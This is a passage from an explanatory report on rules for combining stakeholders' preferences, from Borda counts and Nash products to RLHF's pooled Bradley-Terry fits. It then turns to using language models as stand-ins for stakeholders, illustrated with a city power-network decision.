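Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use rankings alone. The weighted sum follows unanimous preferences, has no dictator and, because joint scores are numbers, always produces a ranking. The theorem does not cover it because it also uses the size of each difference. B beats A because the residents and the regulator together gain more from it (0.20 and 0.08) than the operators lose (0.14). If the operators lost 0.40 instead, A would win even though no party's ranking had changed, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

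This requires the 0.14 and the 0.20 to be in the same unit. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, call such direct comparisons between groups difficult to justify in advance. Sen proved in 1970 that replacing rankings with scores does not avoid the impossibility if each party's scores have their own arbitrary unit and zero.

### Four other rules on the city's numbers

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a party ranks below it. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, who worked on bargaining, multiplies the parties' scores for each option. The worst-off rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks options by the score of their least satisfied party. Option B wins under all three rules, as it does under majority comparison and the equal-weight sum.

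| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority comparisons won | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda points | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Product of the three scores | 0.151 | 0.209 | 0.156 |
| Worst-off party's score | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

This agreement lets the city choose B without settling which rule is right. In the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, however, three rules pick three different winners because of a majority cycle. Among the alternatives X, Y and Z, X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8.

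Majority comparison suits decisions where voters have similar amounts at stake and their scores cannot be trusted. It ignores how strongly each voter prefers an option, so two parties with a slight preference can outvote a third for whom the result would be disastrous. The city would also need a second rule in case the majority preferences form a cycle.

The Borda count always produces a ranking, apart from ties, and favours options that most people find tolerable. But an option that nobody ranks first can change the winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although a majority puts blue first. Without green, blue would beat red by three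 votes to two.

The blue voters could also win by lying. If all three put red last, red drops to 4 points, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. The Borda count therefore works best when the list of options is fixed and the respondents, such as a panel of experts, have little reason to manipulate the result.

Changing the units of one party's scores doesn't affect the ranking by product. Tripling the residents' scores made C the winner under the sum, but it multiplies all three products by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The ranking can change, however, with the choice of each party's zero point. Nash measured each party's gain from what it would have without an agreement. If the residents' present service is worth 0.5 to them, A makes them worse off, and their gains are 0.1 from B and 0.2 from C. With the other parties' zeros unchanged, C now beats B by 0.044 to 0.035.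 The product therefore suits a negotiation in which each party can actually refuse and everyone knows what would happen then. It also gives parties a reason to exaggerate how well off they already are.

The worst-off rule suits decisions in which a low score means serious harm, such as losing power in winter. It requires the city to compare levels of satisfaction between parties, and it ignores every party except the worst off. For example, an option that gave all three parties 0.58 would beat one that gave the operators 0.57 and the other two 0.95. In the table, the rule puts A above C by 0.01, although two of the three parties prefer C.

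Moore and colleagues explain that the sum, the product and the worst-off rule belong to one family. Bergup and colleagues used the power mean for objectives, but it can also be applied to the parties' scores. It then moves from the sum to the product as its exponent falls from 1 to 0, and approaches the worst-off rule when the exponent is very negative. An organisation that finds the sum too harsh on losers and the worst-off rule too extreme can choose an exponent in between.

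### Do people judge compromises by the sum or the product?

Moore and colleagues asked American adults on a crowdwork platform to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three equal-sized groups. In one scenario, the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
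| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal wins under the sum, and the third wins under the product. Other scenarios involved waiting times, travel times or years of life. Some participants saw charts of the outcomes, while others saw only the numbers.

In scenarios where the two formulas gave different answers, participants who saw charts chose the product's answer 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the chart, and the sum's answer at most 18% of the time. This held even for the chart designed to represent the sum, in which the best proposal covers the largest area. Participants who saw no charts chose the product's answer 54% of the time and the sum's answer 17% of the time.

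The result without charts is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those participants probably struggled with the numbers. When both formulas favoured the same proposal, participants without charts picked it only 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Participants with charts picked it at least 64% of the time.

The worst-off rule would also select the third proposal above, so a scenario like this cannot show whether people favor the product or simply favor equality. Moore and colleagues therefore tested cases in which the product and the worst-off rule gave different results, and others in which the product gave a different result from a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product's result in both. The wording is still a problem, because "best compromise" may suggest that everyone should get something. People might answer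 differently if asked which proposal the health department should adopt.

The choice of formula often makes no difference. The sum and the product led to different decisions in 15% of nearly 99,000 cases from one dataset of moral dilemmas, but in only about 1% of cases from two others. An organisation can calculate both, and needs to defend its choice of formula only if the decisions differ.

### Setting minimum requirements

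If the parties disagree about a threshold, Bachmann and colleagues favour the median because it limits the influence of outliers and strategic voting.

Suppose the operators want a minimum coverage of 0.3, the regulator 0.55 and the residents 0.7. The median is 0.55, which rules out A and leaves B and C. The residents cannot raise it by demanding more, since their figure is already above it. If the city used the average, the threshold would be 0.52, and the residents could raise it to 0.62 by demanding 1.0, which would leave only C, their favourite.

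Setting a threshold at the median can leave a minority's needs unmet. If 60% of the people consulted would accept poor coverage, the median is one of their figures, however badly the other 40% need a reliable supply. Thresholds set separately can also conflict. If the medians were 0.6 for coverage and 0.6 for cost saving, none of the three configurations would meet both. Bachmann and colleagues know of no method that chooses metrics and thresholds jointly, with fairness guarantees.

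They suggest choosing the metrics themselves by multi-winner voting, which elects a set of candidates instead of one. Suppose 100 people choose three metrics, 60 of them approve only measures of cost, and 40 approve only measures of coverage. If the three most approved metrics win, all three will measure cost. Justified representation prevents this by requiring that when at least a third of the voters (1/k for k places) approve the same metric, at least one of those voters must approve a metric in the chosen set. The 40 voters are more than a third, so if they all approve the same metric, the set must include a measure of coverage.

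*Metritocracy* (2025) applies a similar principle to shortening a long list of benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a voter that ranks the AI models. If enough benchmarks rank the same model near the top, the shortlist must include at least one that does.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

A veto protects a party more strongly than a vote does. If each of the city's parties vetoed its last choice, the operators would remove C, the residents and the regulator would both remove A, and B would remain. With many parties and few options, however, vetoes might remove every option.

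The economist Hervé Moulin solved this by limiting a group's vetoes to slightly less than its share of the options. According to the definition in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a group of x people out of n can block

⌈(x/n) × m − 1⌉

of m options, where the brackets mean rounding up. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. One of the city's three parties can block none of the three options, and two parties together can block one. The residents and the regulator both rank A last, so A is out. Only the operators rank C last, so B and C remain. If "do not deploy" were added as a fourth option, each party could block one option alone.

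A group can block an option only if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that without this requirement, voters could block every option. Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Each voter alone can block their last choice, and together they can block b because each prefers another option to it.

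*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) extends proportional vetoes to decisions about which options society should consent to. A minority with a fifth of the votes should be able to exclude the options most harmful to it, up to a fifth of the total. Voters cannot help block an option they approve of.

Proportional vetoes work well when the list of possible uses is long and some of them would badly hurt a minority. They work less well for a list as short as the city's, where adding one option can give every party a new veto.

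### Finding a mixture that every party accepts

Sometimes every option fails at least one party's minimum standard, but a random mixture of the options would satisfy everyone. A mixture can be practical for software, since a company could send 90% of requests to a powerful model and 10% to a more cautious one. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) shows how to find such a mixture by asking only yes-or-no questions. The table gives the paper's example, in which a party accepts a mixture if the party's average utility reaches its minimum.

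| Party | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture of 25%, 60%, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The second party rejects option 1, the third rejects option 2, and the first rejects option 3, but all three accept the mixture.

The procedure has no access to the utilities or the minimums. The parties say in turn whether they accept a proposed mixture. When one refuses, the procedure works out exactly which mixtures that party would accept. The party first says yes or no to each option alone. The procedure then combines a rejected option with an accepted one and repeatedly halves the range of probabilities to find where the party's answer changes from "no" to "yes". The first party, for instance, accepts a mixture of options 1 and 3 if the probability of option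 1 is at least 50%.

Under expected utility theory, a party's acceptable mixtures lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a few of these turning points are enough to determine the boundary. The procedure then proposes a mixture on the acceptable side of every boundary found so far. It stops when all parties agree or when no such mixture exists. The second outcome proves that the options are inadequate, and it would happen if two parties each insisted on at least a 60% chance of a different option.

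A proof that none of the options will work is valuable because the organisation then knows to improve its options instead of holding more meetings. The procedure also doesn't require comparing utilities between parties. When there are many parties and few options, a randomised version needs to find the boundaries of only a small share of the parties on average.

The method assumes that people can judge precise probabilities and never contradict themselves, which is demanding for residents. It finds an acceptable mixture, but not necessarily the best one. Each party can also gain by overstating its minimum. If no mixture satisfies everyone, finding the one that satisfies the most parties is computationally hard in general, even when all the utilities are known. A mixture makes sense for the city only if the city can switch between configurations.

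### Pooling everyone's comparisons in one model

Developers of chatbots usually do not choose an aggregation rule explicitly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect comparisons of responses from many people, fit one Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons, and train the chatbot to produce responses with high fitted scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this amounts to a Borda count. If every pair is compared equally often and each option can have any score, the fitted scores rank the options by their average share of comparisons won.

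This is because, at the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as it actually had. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so the option with more wins must have the higher score. If each of the city's parties compared every pair once, B would win four comparisons, C three and A two, so the pooled model would rank them B, C, A.

The pooled model therefore has the faults of the Borda count, including an incentive to lie about one's preferences. It also ignores how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, the US federal grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps most users slightly but harms poorer students a great deal. The researchers propose estimating a range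 of scores for each response instead of one number, so that developers can at least see where people disagree.

#### How the fit can reverse a unanimous preference

If the pooled model can give each option its own score, it never reverses a preference that everyone shares. But to score new options, a model has to calculate the scores from the options' features, for example as a weighted sum. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the fitted model can then rank an option below one that everyone likes less. The result holds for the Bradley-Terry model and a wide class of similar methods, even when everyone ranks all the options.

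Suppose five people compare four options. Four of them care only about cost saving, and the fifth cares only about coverage.

| Option | Cost saving | Coverage | Comparisons won, out of 15 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2 | −0.69 |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.90 | 7 | −0.73 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.14 |
| S | 0.90 | 0.00 | 12 | 1.11 |

Q is better than P on both objectives, so all five people prefer it. But the weights that best fit all the comparisons are 1.23 for cost saving and −1.02 for coverage, which puts P above Q. Nobody dislikes coverage, but its weight is negative because four of the five people choose R over P, giving up 0.7 of coverage for 0.1 of cost saving. These four are indifferent to coverage, but this can't be seen from the comparisons, and the fitted weights account for their choice by counting coverage as bad.

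This matters most for new options. An option that scored 0.95 on cost saving and 0.30 on coverage would be better than S for all five people, but the model would give it 0.86, compared with 1.11 for S. An organisation can avoid this by fitting each person's weights separately and then adding up the scores, because the sum cannot reverse a preference that everyone shares. Fitting weights separately requires enough answers from each person, whereas a pooled model can use one answer from each of a million people.

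Ge and colleagues propose another remedy, which counts how many other options each option beats by majority. Their rule considers only the options that some set of weights could rank first, and gives first place to the one with the most victories. It fills the remaining places in the same way and never reverses a unanimous preference. In the example, it gives S, R, Q, P, the order that four of the five people prefer.

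#### Replies and attempted repairs

A more flexible model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and for some small neural networks. They attribute this to disagreement, which keeps the model's weights small because a large score difference on a disputed pair fits badly whichever way it goes. The model then uses its limited weights to fit the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences, at the expense of the rest.

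Choosing the comparisons more carefully may therefore help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear model respects unanimity if the differences between the compared options point equally often in every direction and are all the same size. Real data will not be that regular, but organisations control which pairs they ask about. Even with data that meet these conditions, the model can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

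*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the fitting method instead. On both synthetic and real data, its algorithm violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model did. Ordinary RLHF does respect majorities if only one person labels each pair, according to a result that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits to Xiao and colleagues. A consultation that puts the same question to several parties does not meet that condition.

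### Rules that give more than one answer

No single set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, which assign each option a probability. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it by average majority margin. An option that beats every other by majority gets a probability of 1, so the city would choose B. In the 23-voter cycle, Y gets 64%, X 27% and Z 9%.

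Maximal lotteries satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to probabilities, so adding an unpopular option does not change the result as it can under the Borda count. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates maximal lotteries. This method trains a model whose responses people prefer to any other model's at least half the time. The approach suits a chatbot, which answers the same question many times, better than a one-time decision.

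This kind of lottery does not protect minorities. If 60% of people rank one response first, that response gets a probability of 1 and the responses preferred by the other 40% get 0. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims for probabilities that reflect each group's share of the population, and proves that no rule can guarantee this while always selecting an option that beats all others by majority. Its method has a setting that balances the two aims, so a developer has to decide openly how much to favour the majority.

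Pooled pairwise comparisons leave out some information about minorities. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) describes two populations choosing among six language models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In the second, ten equal-sized groups have different rankings. Both populations produce the same percentages for every pair of models, so majority comparison, the Borda count, the Bradley-Terry model and maximal lotteries give the same result for both. A shortlist of a, b and c includes every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first it gives 40% of users only the three models they like least.

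Haghtalab and colleagues therefore require local stability, which means that for a shortlist of k models, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same excluded model to everything on the list. The shortlist above fails for the first population because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three models. The researchers ask each user several linked questions to learn who holds which combination of preferences, and their method guarantees local stability to within a constant factor.

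They tested it in a simulation based on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, with 20 models and a separate ranking for each of 20 kinds of task. When users within each kind of task mostly agreed, the usual Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top five models, while the new rankings satisfied it for shortlists of every length. The method has to choose which comparisons each user sees, so an organisation cannot apply it to answers already collected. It also helps only where several systems can be offered at once, so the city could use it to choose two configurations for different districts but not one for the whole network.

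## Putting a language model in a stakeholder's place

All the methods described so far need answers from people, and some need many answers. Nearly half the people who began the heart transplant study dropped out. A language model can cheaply answer hundreds of comparisons without dropping out.

The usual reasons for using language models as stand-ins for stakeholders are cost and fatigue. In MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, the engineer Anjali Parashar explains that people who judge hundreds or thousands of scenarios can become tired and inconsistent. Stand-ins can also answer for groups that are hard to reach, such as the parents missing from all 38 studies of AI tools in schools. This use is risky because nobody can check a stand-in's answers against the views of a group that hasn't been asked what it wants.

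### Four ways to use a stand-in

What a stand-in has to get right depends on what the model has to work from.

| Input to the model | Example for the city | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| A written criterion | "Prefer wider coverage, or lower cost if coverage is close" | Apply the criterion the same way every time |
| A role or demographic description | "A resident of an underserved district" | Know what such people want and how much they differ |
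| One person's own earlier answers | A resident's past choices and comments | Predict that person's answers to new questions |
| The concerns of all groups at once | The three parties' objectives and a request for a fair compromise | Judge how well each option serves each party, and give each party the weight the city intends |

A model that is given a written criterion doesn't need any information about the residents. The person who writes the criterion has to know what the residents want, and if that person is wrong, the model will still apply the criterion as written.

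A role description leaves much more for the model to infer. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) used role descriptions to predict which risks of an AI system would concern each group. The systems were a medical assistant that decides who needs surgery, a self-driving vehicle and a fraud detector. GPT-4o listed nine groups for each system, such as surgeons, patients and nurses for the medical assistant. A tool based on a language model then picked risks from IBM's catalogue for each group. The simulated groups disagreed about 20 of 30 risks for fraud detection, 14 of 25 for the vehicle and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant.

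These figures do not show that real surgeons and patients disagree. The researchers described each group's situation in six slightly different wordings and kept a risk only if it came up in every wording that produced any risks. A risk that came up six times for patients but five times for nurses therefore counted as a disagreement, although the difference might be noise. The results are more useful as a list of concerns to raise with real surgeons and patients. Someone should also check the list of groups, because GPT-4o wrote that too.

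Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that a good stand-in for a particular person leads to outcomes worth as much, on average, as those the person's own participation would produce, under every decision procedure being considered. The stand-in doesn't have to reproduce the person's words. Suppose the regulator's stand-in ranks the configurations B, A, C, when the regulator's own ranking is B, C, A. B still wins under majority comparison, so the mistake is harmless. But if B became unavailable, the mistake would make A win instead of C. Jarrett and colleagues also warn that small errors can compound when a decision takes several rounds.

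A language model that balances all the groups' preferences at once replaces both the stakeholders and the aggregation rule. It can misjudge what a group prefers or combine the groups' preferences badly, and it is hard to tell which mistake it has made.

### How SEED-SET tests a power grid

Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, give a detailed example of a stand-in that applies a written criterion. The researchers, from MIT and the defence company Saab, wanted to find revealing test cases before anyone deploys an AI system. In one application, which is close to the city's problem, each test case is a plan for placing small energy sources, such as solar inverters and batteries, on a standard model of a power network. For the larger network, a plan has 40 numbers: 20 yes-or-no decisions about locations and 20 power limits.

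A simulator calculates each plan's outcome profile on four objectives. These are fairness (how even the voltage is across the network), cost, priority (how well the plan serves underserved or rural areas) and resilience. Simulations take time, so SEED-SET uses two statistical models to decide which plans are worth testing:

- The objective model predicts a plan's four scores from its 40 numbers.
- The preference model predicts how much the stakeholder would like an outcome profile, based on the four scores.

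The objective model and the preference model are both Gaussian processes, which predict an output for any input and measure the uncertainty of that prediction. The uncertainty is small near tested cases and grows with distance from them. The objective model is fitted to the simulator's results, and the preference model is fitted to answers to pairwise comparisons through a probit model.

Splitting the problem this way makes preferences easier to learn, because they depend on four numbers instead of 40. Parashar and colleagues also tried a single Gaussian process that predicted the preference directly from the plan. It did better than random search on a small network but failed on the larger one.

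To choose the next pair of plans, the software looks for the highest total of three quantities:

value of testing = information about objectives + information about preferences + expected preference.

The first term is large where the objective model is uncertain, and the second where the preference model is uncertain. The third favours plans that the stakeholder would probably like. The adaptive methods for fitting weights had no such term because they were designed only to learn a person's preferences, while SEED-SET is also designed to collect cases that score well on those preferences. In a separate test with a firefighting drone, the third term alone worked better than the first two together, but all three together worked best.

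The simulator then calculates both plans' outcome profiles, and GPT-4o picks one. The prompt describes the task, explains what each objective means, and gives the two profiles and the criterion. GPT-4o has to answer 1 or 2 and justify its choice by referring to the numbers. The new results then update both statistical models, and the cycle repeats.

### The criterion is not a weighted sum

Under the criterion for the power grid, GPT-4o should pick the plan with the higher priority score. If the two scores are within 0.5 of each other, it should pick the cheaper plan. It should ignore fairness and resilience.

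To measure how well the search worked, however, Parashar and colleagues used a weighted sum with weights of (0, −0.5, 1, 0) for fairness, cost, priority and resilience:

score = priority − 0.5 × cost.

Under this formula, one point of priority is always worth two points of cost. Under the criterion, a priority gap of more than 0.5 outweighs any saving, and a smaller gap matters only if the costs are equal.

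The city's configurations show how much the two can differ. If coverage stands for priority and cost is 1 minus cost saving, the formula gives A 0.15, B 0.35 and C 0.50.

| Pair | Difference in coverage | Choice under the criterion | Choice under the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | A | B |
| B and C | 0.3 | B | C |
| A and C | 0.7 | C | C |

The two disagree on two of the three pairs. Worse, the criterion puts A above B, B above C, and C above A. Majority voting can also produce a cycle like this, but here it comes from a single respondent who follows instructions perfectly. No scoring formula can reproduce the cycle, and neither can SEED-SET's preference model, because it gives each outcome profile a single score.

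How often this happened in the real test depends on how widely the priority scores were spread. If most gaps were much larger than 0.5, the criterion would mostly rank by priority and produce few cycles.

Parashar and colleagues checked the formula against GPT-4o's choices. They had GPT-4o compare many pairs of the plans found during the search, and calculated a rating for each plan from its wins and losses. The ratings followed roughly the same trends as the formula's scores. This is reasonable evidence that the formula can compare search methods, and by the formula's scores SEED-SET found up to twice as many of the best test cases as the alternatives. It is weaker evidence about individual choices, because the ratings, like the formula, reduce each plan to one number and so hide any cycles in GPT-4o's choices.

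### How steadily GPT-4o applied a criterion

The main robustness checks used the firefighting drone rather than the power grid. GPT-4o compared two scenes and had to prefer the one with more chemical damage and a higher risk that the fire would spread, because harder scenes make better tests. It was therefore used to choose useful tests rather than to represent the people affected by a fire.

The scenes found late in the search had an average score of 5.23 with the usual settings. The average was 5.40 across five levels of randomness in the model's answers (its "temperature"), 5.26 across three versions of the prompt, and 5.37 across three OpenAI models. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation, which was between 0.56 and 0.58 each time.

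These results show that the search still works when the settings change, but they don't show how often GPT-4o changed its answer to the same question. The criterion was also easy to apply, because there is only one right answer when one scene is higher on both measures, and even the vaguest prompt named both measures.

For the power grid, the researchers tried two stakeholders, one who cared mainly about priority and one who wanted low cost. The best plans for each had the expected strengths.

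They also asked GPT-4o to find a fair compromise among four groups. Policymakers and community advocates cared about fairness and priority, and market operators cared about cost. Utility operators cared about resilience and cost in one version, but only about resilience in the other. Listing cost as a concern for two groups instead of one led the search to much cheaper plans, which also had lower priority scores.

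Some shift is appropriate if a second group cares about cost. But nobody had set any weights, so GPT-4o determined the size of the shift. Anyone who wanted cheaper plans could easily have exploited this double counting by adding cost to another group's list.

SEED-SET is good evidence that a language model can apply a stated criterion consistently, but not that affected people would accept the criterion, because the researchers asked none of them. They plan a user study of whether the test cases help with real decisions. They also point out in *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, a web page about the method, that a survey of real stakeholders could replace the language model without any other change to the software.

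A few lines of code could apply a criterion as precise as the one for the power grid without errors, so the city wouldn't need a language model for it. A language model is more useful for criteria that are too vague to program, such as "a fair compromise". But the vaguer the criterion, the more the answers depend on how the model interprets it, and the harder they are to check.

#### The check against travel data

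Parashar and colleagues compared the model's picks with real behaviour once, using data on how people travelled between Sydney and Melbourne. They gave the model data on 12 travellers, then had it pick which of two simulated travellers was more likely to fly. The table compares the averages for its picks with those for real air travellers.

| Measure | Real air travellers | The model's picks |
|---|---|---|
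| Travel time | 125 | 115 |
| Waiting time | 47 | 87 |
| Vehicle cost | 98 | 135 |
| General cost | 114 | 153 |
| Household income | 42 | 63 |
| Party size | 1.57 | 1.53 |

Travel time and party size match the real figures well, but the waiting time is nearly double. The researchers attribute this to the simulator, which produced long waits more often than they occur in the real data. That may be right, but the simulator could equally be responsible for the close matches. Hiding some real travellers' choices and having the model predict them would be more informative.

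### Stand-ins that learn from their own person

A language model standing in for a stakeholder can question that person instead of following a criterion that someone else wrote. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, did this for auctions in which people bid on bundles of items. Even six items form 63 possible bundles, too many for most people to value one by one.

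Each bidder has a stand-in that deals with the auctioneer. The auctioneer collects a bid from every stand-in, calculates an allocation and prices, and asks whether each bidder would be satisfied. If not, the stand-in for any dissatisfied bidder learns more about what that person wants and revises the bid. This continues until everyone is satisfied.

The researchers compared several designs by how many interactions per bidder they needed to reach an allocation worth 75% of the maximum total value. A classical program without a language model needed about ten. A language model that only chose among the same kinds of question did no better. Most of the reduction came from having the model also guess the values of bundles it hadn't asked about, which lowered the number to four. Starting with an open question in plain language lowered it further, to two.

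Wrong guesses could make people pay too much, so Huang and colleagues cut every guessed value by a quarter. They also built a hybrid that starts with guesses, then switches to the classical questions and phases the guesses out, eventually learning the bidder's exact values. A consultation could likewise use a stand-in to narrow the options quickly, then ask the person about the ones that remain.

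*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires even less from people. Some business schools assign courses using a form in which students rate each course and say which ones go well or badly together, but students often make mistakes on it. In the new method, each student also writes one description of what they want, and a language model uses it to answer about 300 comparisons between possible schedules on the student's behalf. A neural network learns the student's preferences from the form and these answers.

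In simulations, this raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3% compared with using the form alone, and 74% of students got a better schedule. An earlier method in which students themselves answered 20 comparisons raised the value by 14.2%.

The stand-in achieved this even though it got only about 72% of the comparisons right. Random mistakes partly cancel out over 300 answers, and the researchers chose a training method that tolerates them. They prove that students' true preferences still fit the training data best if the stand-in is right more than half the time, but in practice it needs to be more accurate than that. In simulations with random mistakes, the value rose by 26.5% at 70% accuracy and by 4.3% at 60%, but fell by 14.2% at 55%.

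The language model gained less at 72% accuracy than the simulated stand-in did at 70%, so its mistakes seem to have done more harm than random ones. The uncertainty is large, but one would expect this if a model misreads a student's description and repeats the error in many comparisons. Asking the model more questions doesn't correct that kind of mistake.

Soumalias and colleagues found that accuracy could fall when a comparison depended on numerical trade-offs. This is a concern for the city, whose comparisons consist entirely of such trade-offs.

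Both studies simulated the people as well as the stand-ins. Huang and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to play the bidders and to represent them, and a model may predict a person's preferences more easily when it also generated that person. They also assumed that bidders answer truthfully. In the course study, a language model turned each simulated student's numerical preferences into a written description, and every course had unlimited places, so students never had to compete. Real people may leave out what matters most to them, or may not know it until they see the options.

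### One model as judge for all the groups

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, tested what happens when one language model judges how well a plan serves a whole group. They wrote 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people with conflicting needs, then made 55 variants of each that changed the wording, order or format but not the content. Three language models scored every variant from 1 to 10.

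The scores often changed when they should have stayed the same. One plan was for a photographer who liked quiet places, a person with limited mobility and a traveller with a tight schedule. Changing only the order in which the plan discussed these three people raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 across five orders. Two of the three models gave different scores to identical text even with the randomness setting at zero. These results contradict the claim on the SEED-SET web page that language models do not suffer from inconsistency.

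Zheng and colleagues explain part of the problem by separating two tasks that a single score combines. The model has to estimate how satisfied each person would be, and it has to decide how much each person counts. They write the score as

score = Σᵢ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε,

where uᵢ is person i's true satisfaction and wᵢ the weight that person should have. The model's errors are δᵢ in the satisfaction, ηᵢ in the weight and ε in the rest of the score. The errors in the weights add up to zero, because giving one person more weight means giving others less.

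Errors in the weights therefore matter only if some people are more satisfied than others. Suppose a model judged the city's configurations and shifted 0.1 of the total weight from the residents to the operators. B's joint score would fall by only 0.003, because B suits both parties about equally. A's would rise by 0.031, and C's would fall by the same amount. Starting from equal weights, a shift of 0.14 would be enough to make A win instead of B, and nobody would see the shift in the final score.

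To measure this effect, the researchers had Gemini report a satisfaction score and a weight for each traveller, then recalculated the totals with equal weights. The table shows how much the total varied between equivalent versions of the same medium- or high-quality plan.

| Scoring method | Variance, 2 travellers | Variance, 8 travellers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Separate scores, weights chosen by the model | 0.61 | 0.96 |
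| Separate scores, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With eight travellers, separate scores and fixed weights cut the variance by more than half. When Gemini chose the weights, changes in them explained only 2% to 7% of the variance on average, and most of the rest came from unstable estimates of satisfaction. But the weights sometimes mattered a great deal. In one case with five travellers, two of whom were very satisfied and two very dissatisfied, a change in the weights alone lowered the plan's score by 0.69 points.

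Asking the model many times and averaging the scores would remove the random part of this error. But the average would still reflect the model's typical weights, which may not be the ones the organisation wants.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DecompR, fixes the weights before the model sees any plan and rates each person's satisfaction separately. A travel planner trained with DecompR scored 7.07 for the group's overall satisfaction, compared with 6.50 for one trained on single overall scores. The DecompR planner also did better on a measure of fairness. Fixed weights may not explain all of the improvement, because DecompR also uses software to check facts such as prices. The researchers tested DecompR only on travel planning.

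I would copy the separation but not the rule for setting the weights. DecompR gives more weight to people whose needs are harder to satisfy. In the paper's example, a traveller with four firm requirements gets a weight of 0.67, and one with none gets 0.09. This rule protects people with real constraints, such as limited mobility, but if the city used it, each party could gain influence by adding demands. The city could instead use a separate stand-in for each party and combine the scores using group weights that it chooses and publishes itself.

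## How closely stand-ins match the people they replace

A stand-in can match the people it replaces at four levels: the average answer of a group, the spread of answers within the group, the choices of one particular person, and the final joint decision. A stand-in that matches at one level may not match at another.

Suppose the city consults five residents of underserved districts. Three of them weight cost saving, coverage and resilience equally, and the other two care only about coverage. Their average weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the same weights used for residents so far. Suppose also that a language model plays "a resident" five times and gives exactly these averages each time.

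| Respondents | A | B | C | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three residents with equal weights | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 | B |
| Two residents who care only about coverage | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | C |
| Five stand-ins with the average weights | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | C |

If the city adds up the scores, the stand-ins produce the same totals as the residents, because a weighted sum depends only on the average weights, which the stand-ins match exactly. But if the city takes a vote, the stand-ins unanimously choose C, which is the wrong decision because the residents choose B by three to two.

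A model could also be wrong about most residents if it shuffled their answers among them, but every rule that treats residents alike would still produce the right result.

### The strongest evidence in favour

Early studies mostly tested averages and differences between groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, recount how models given a short description of a person reproduced splits in public opinion, choices in economic experiments and the results of classic psychology studies. In later work, simulated respondents predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. The models in the early studies are now several generations old.

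The most impressive result for individuals comes from agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built for 1,052 Americans. Each agent answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, in one person's place. The researchers compared the agent's accuracy with how consistently that person answered when asked the same questions twice. This is a sensible benchmark because people change their answers, as the repeated questions about kidney patients showed. Agents built from long interviews came close to the benchmark, while agents given only demographic facts did worse.

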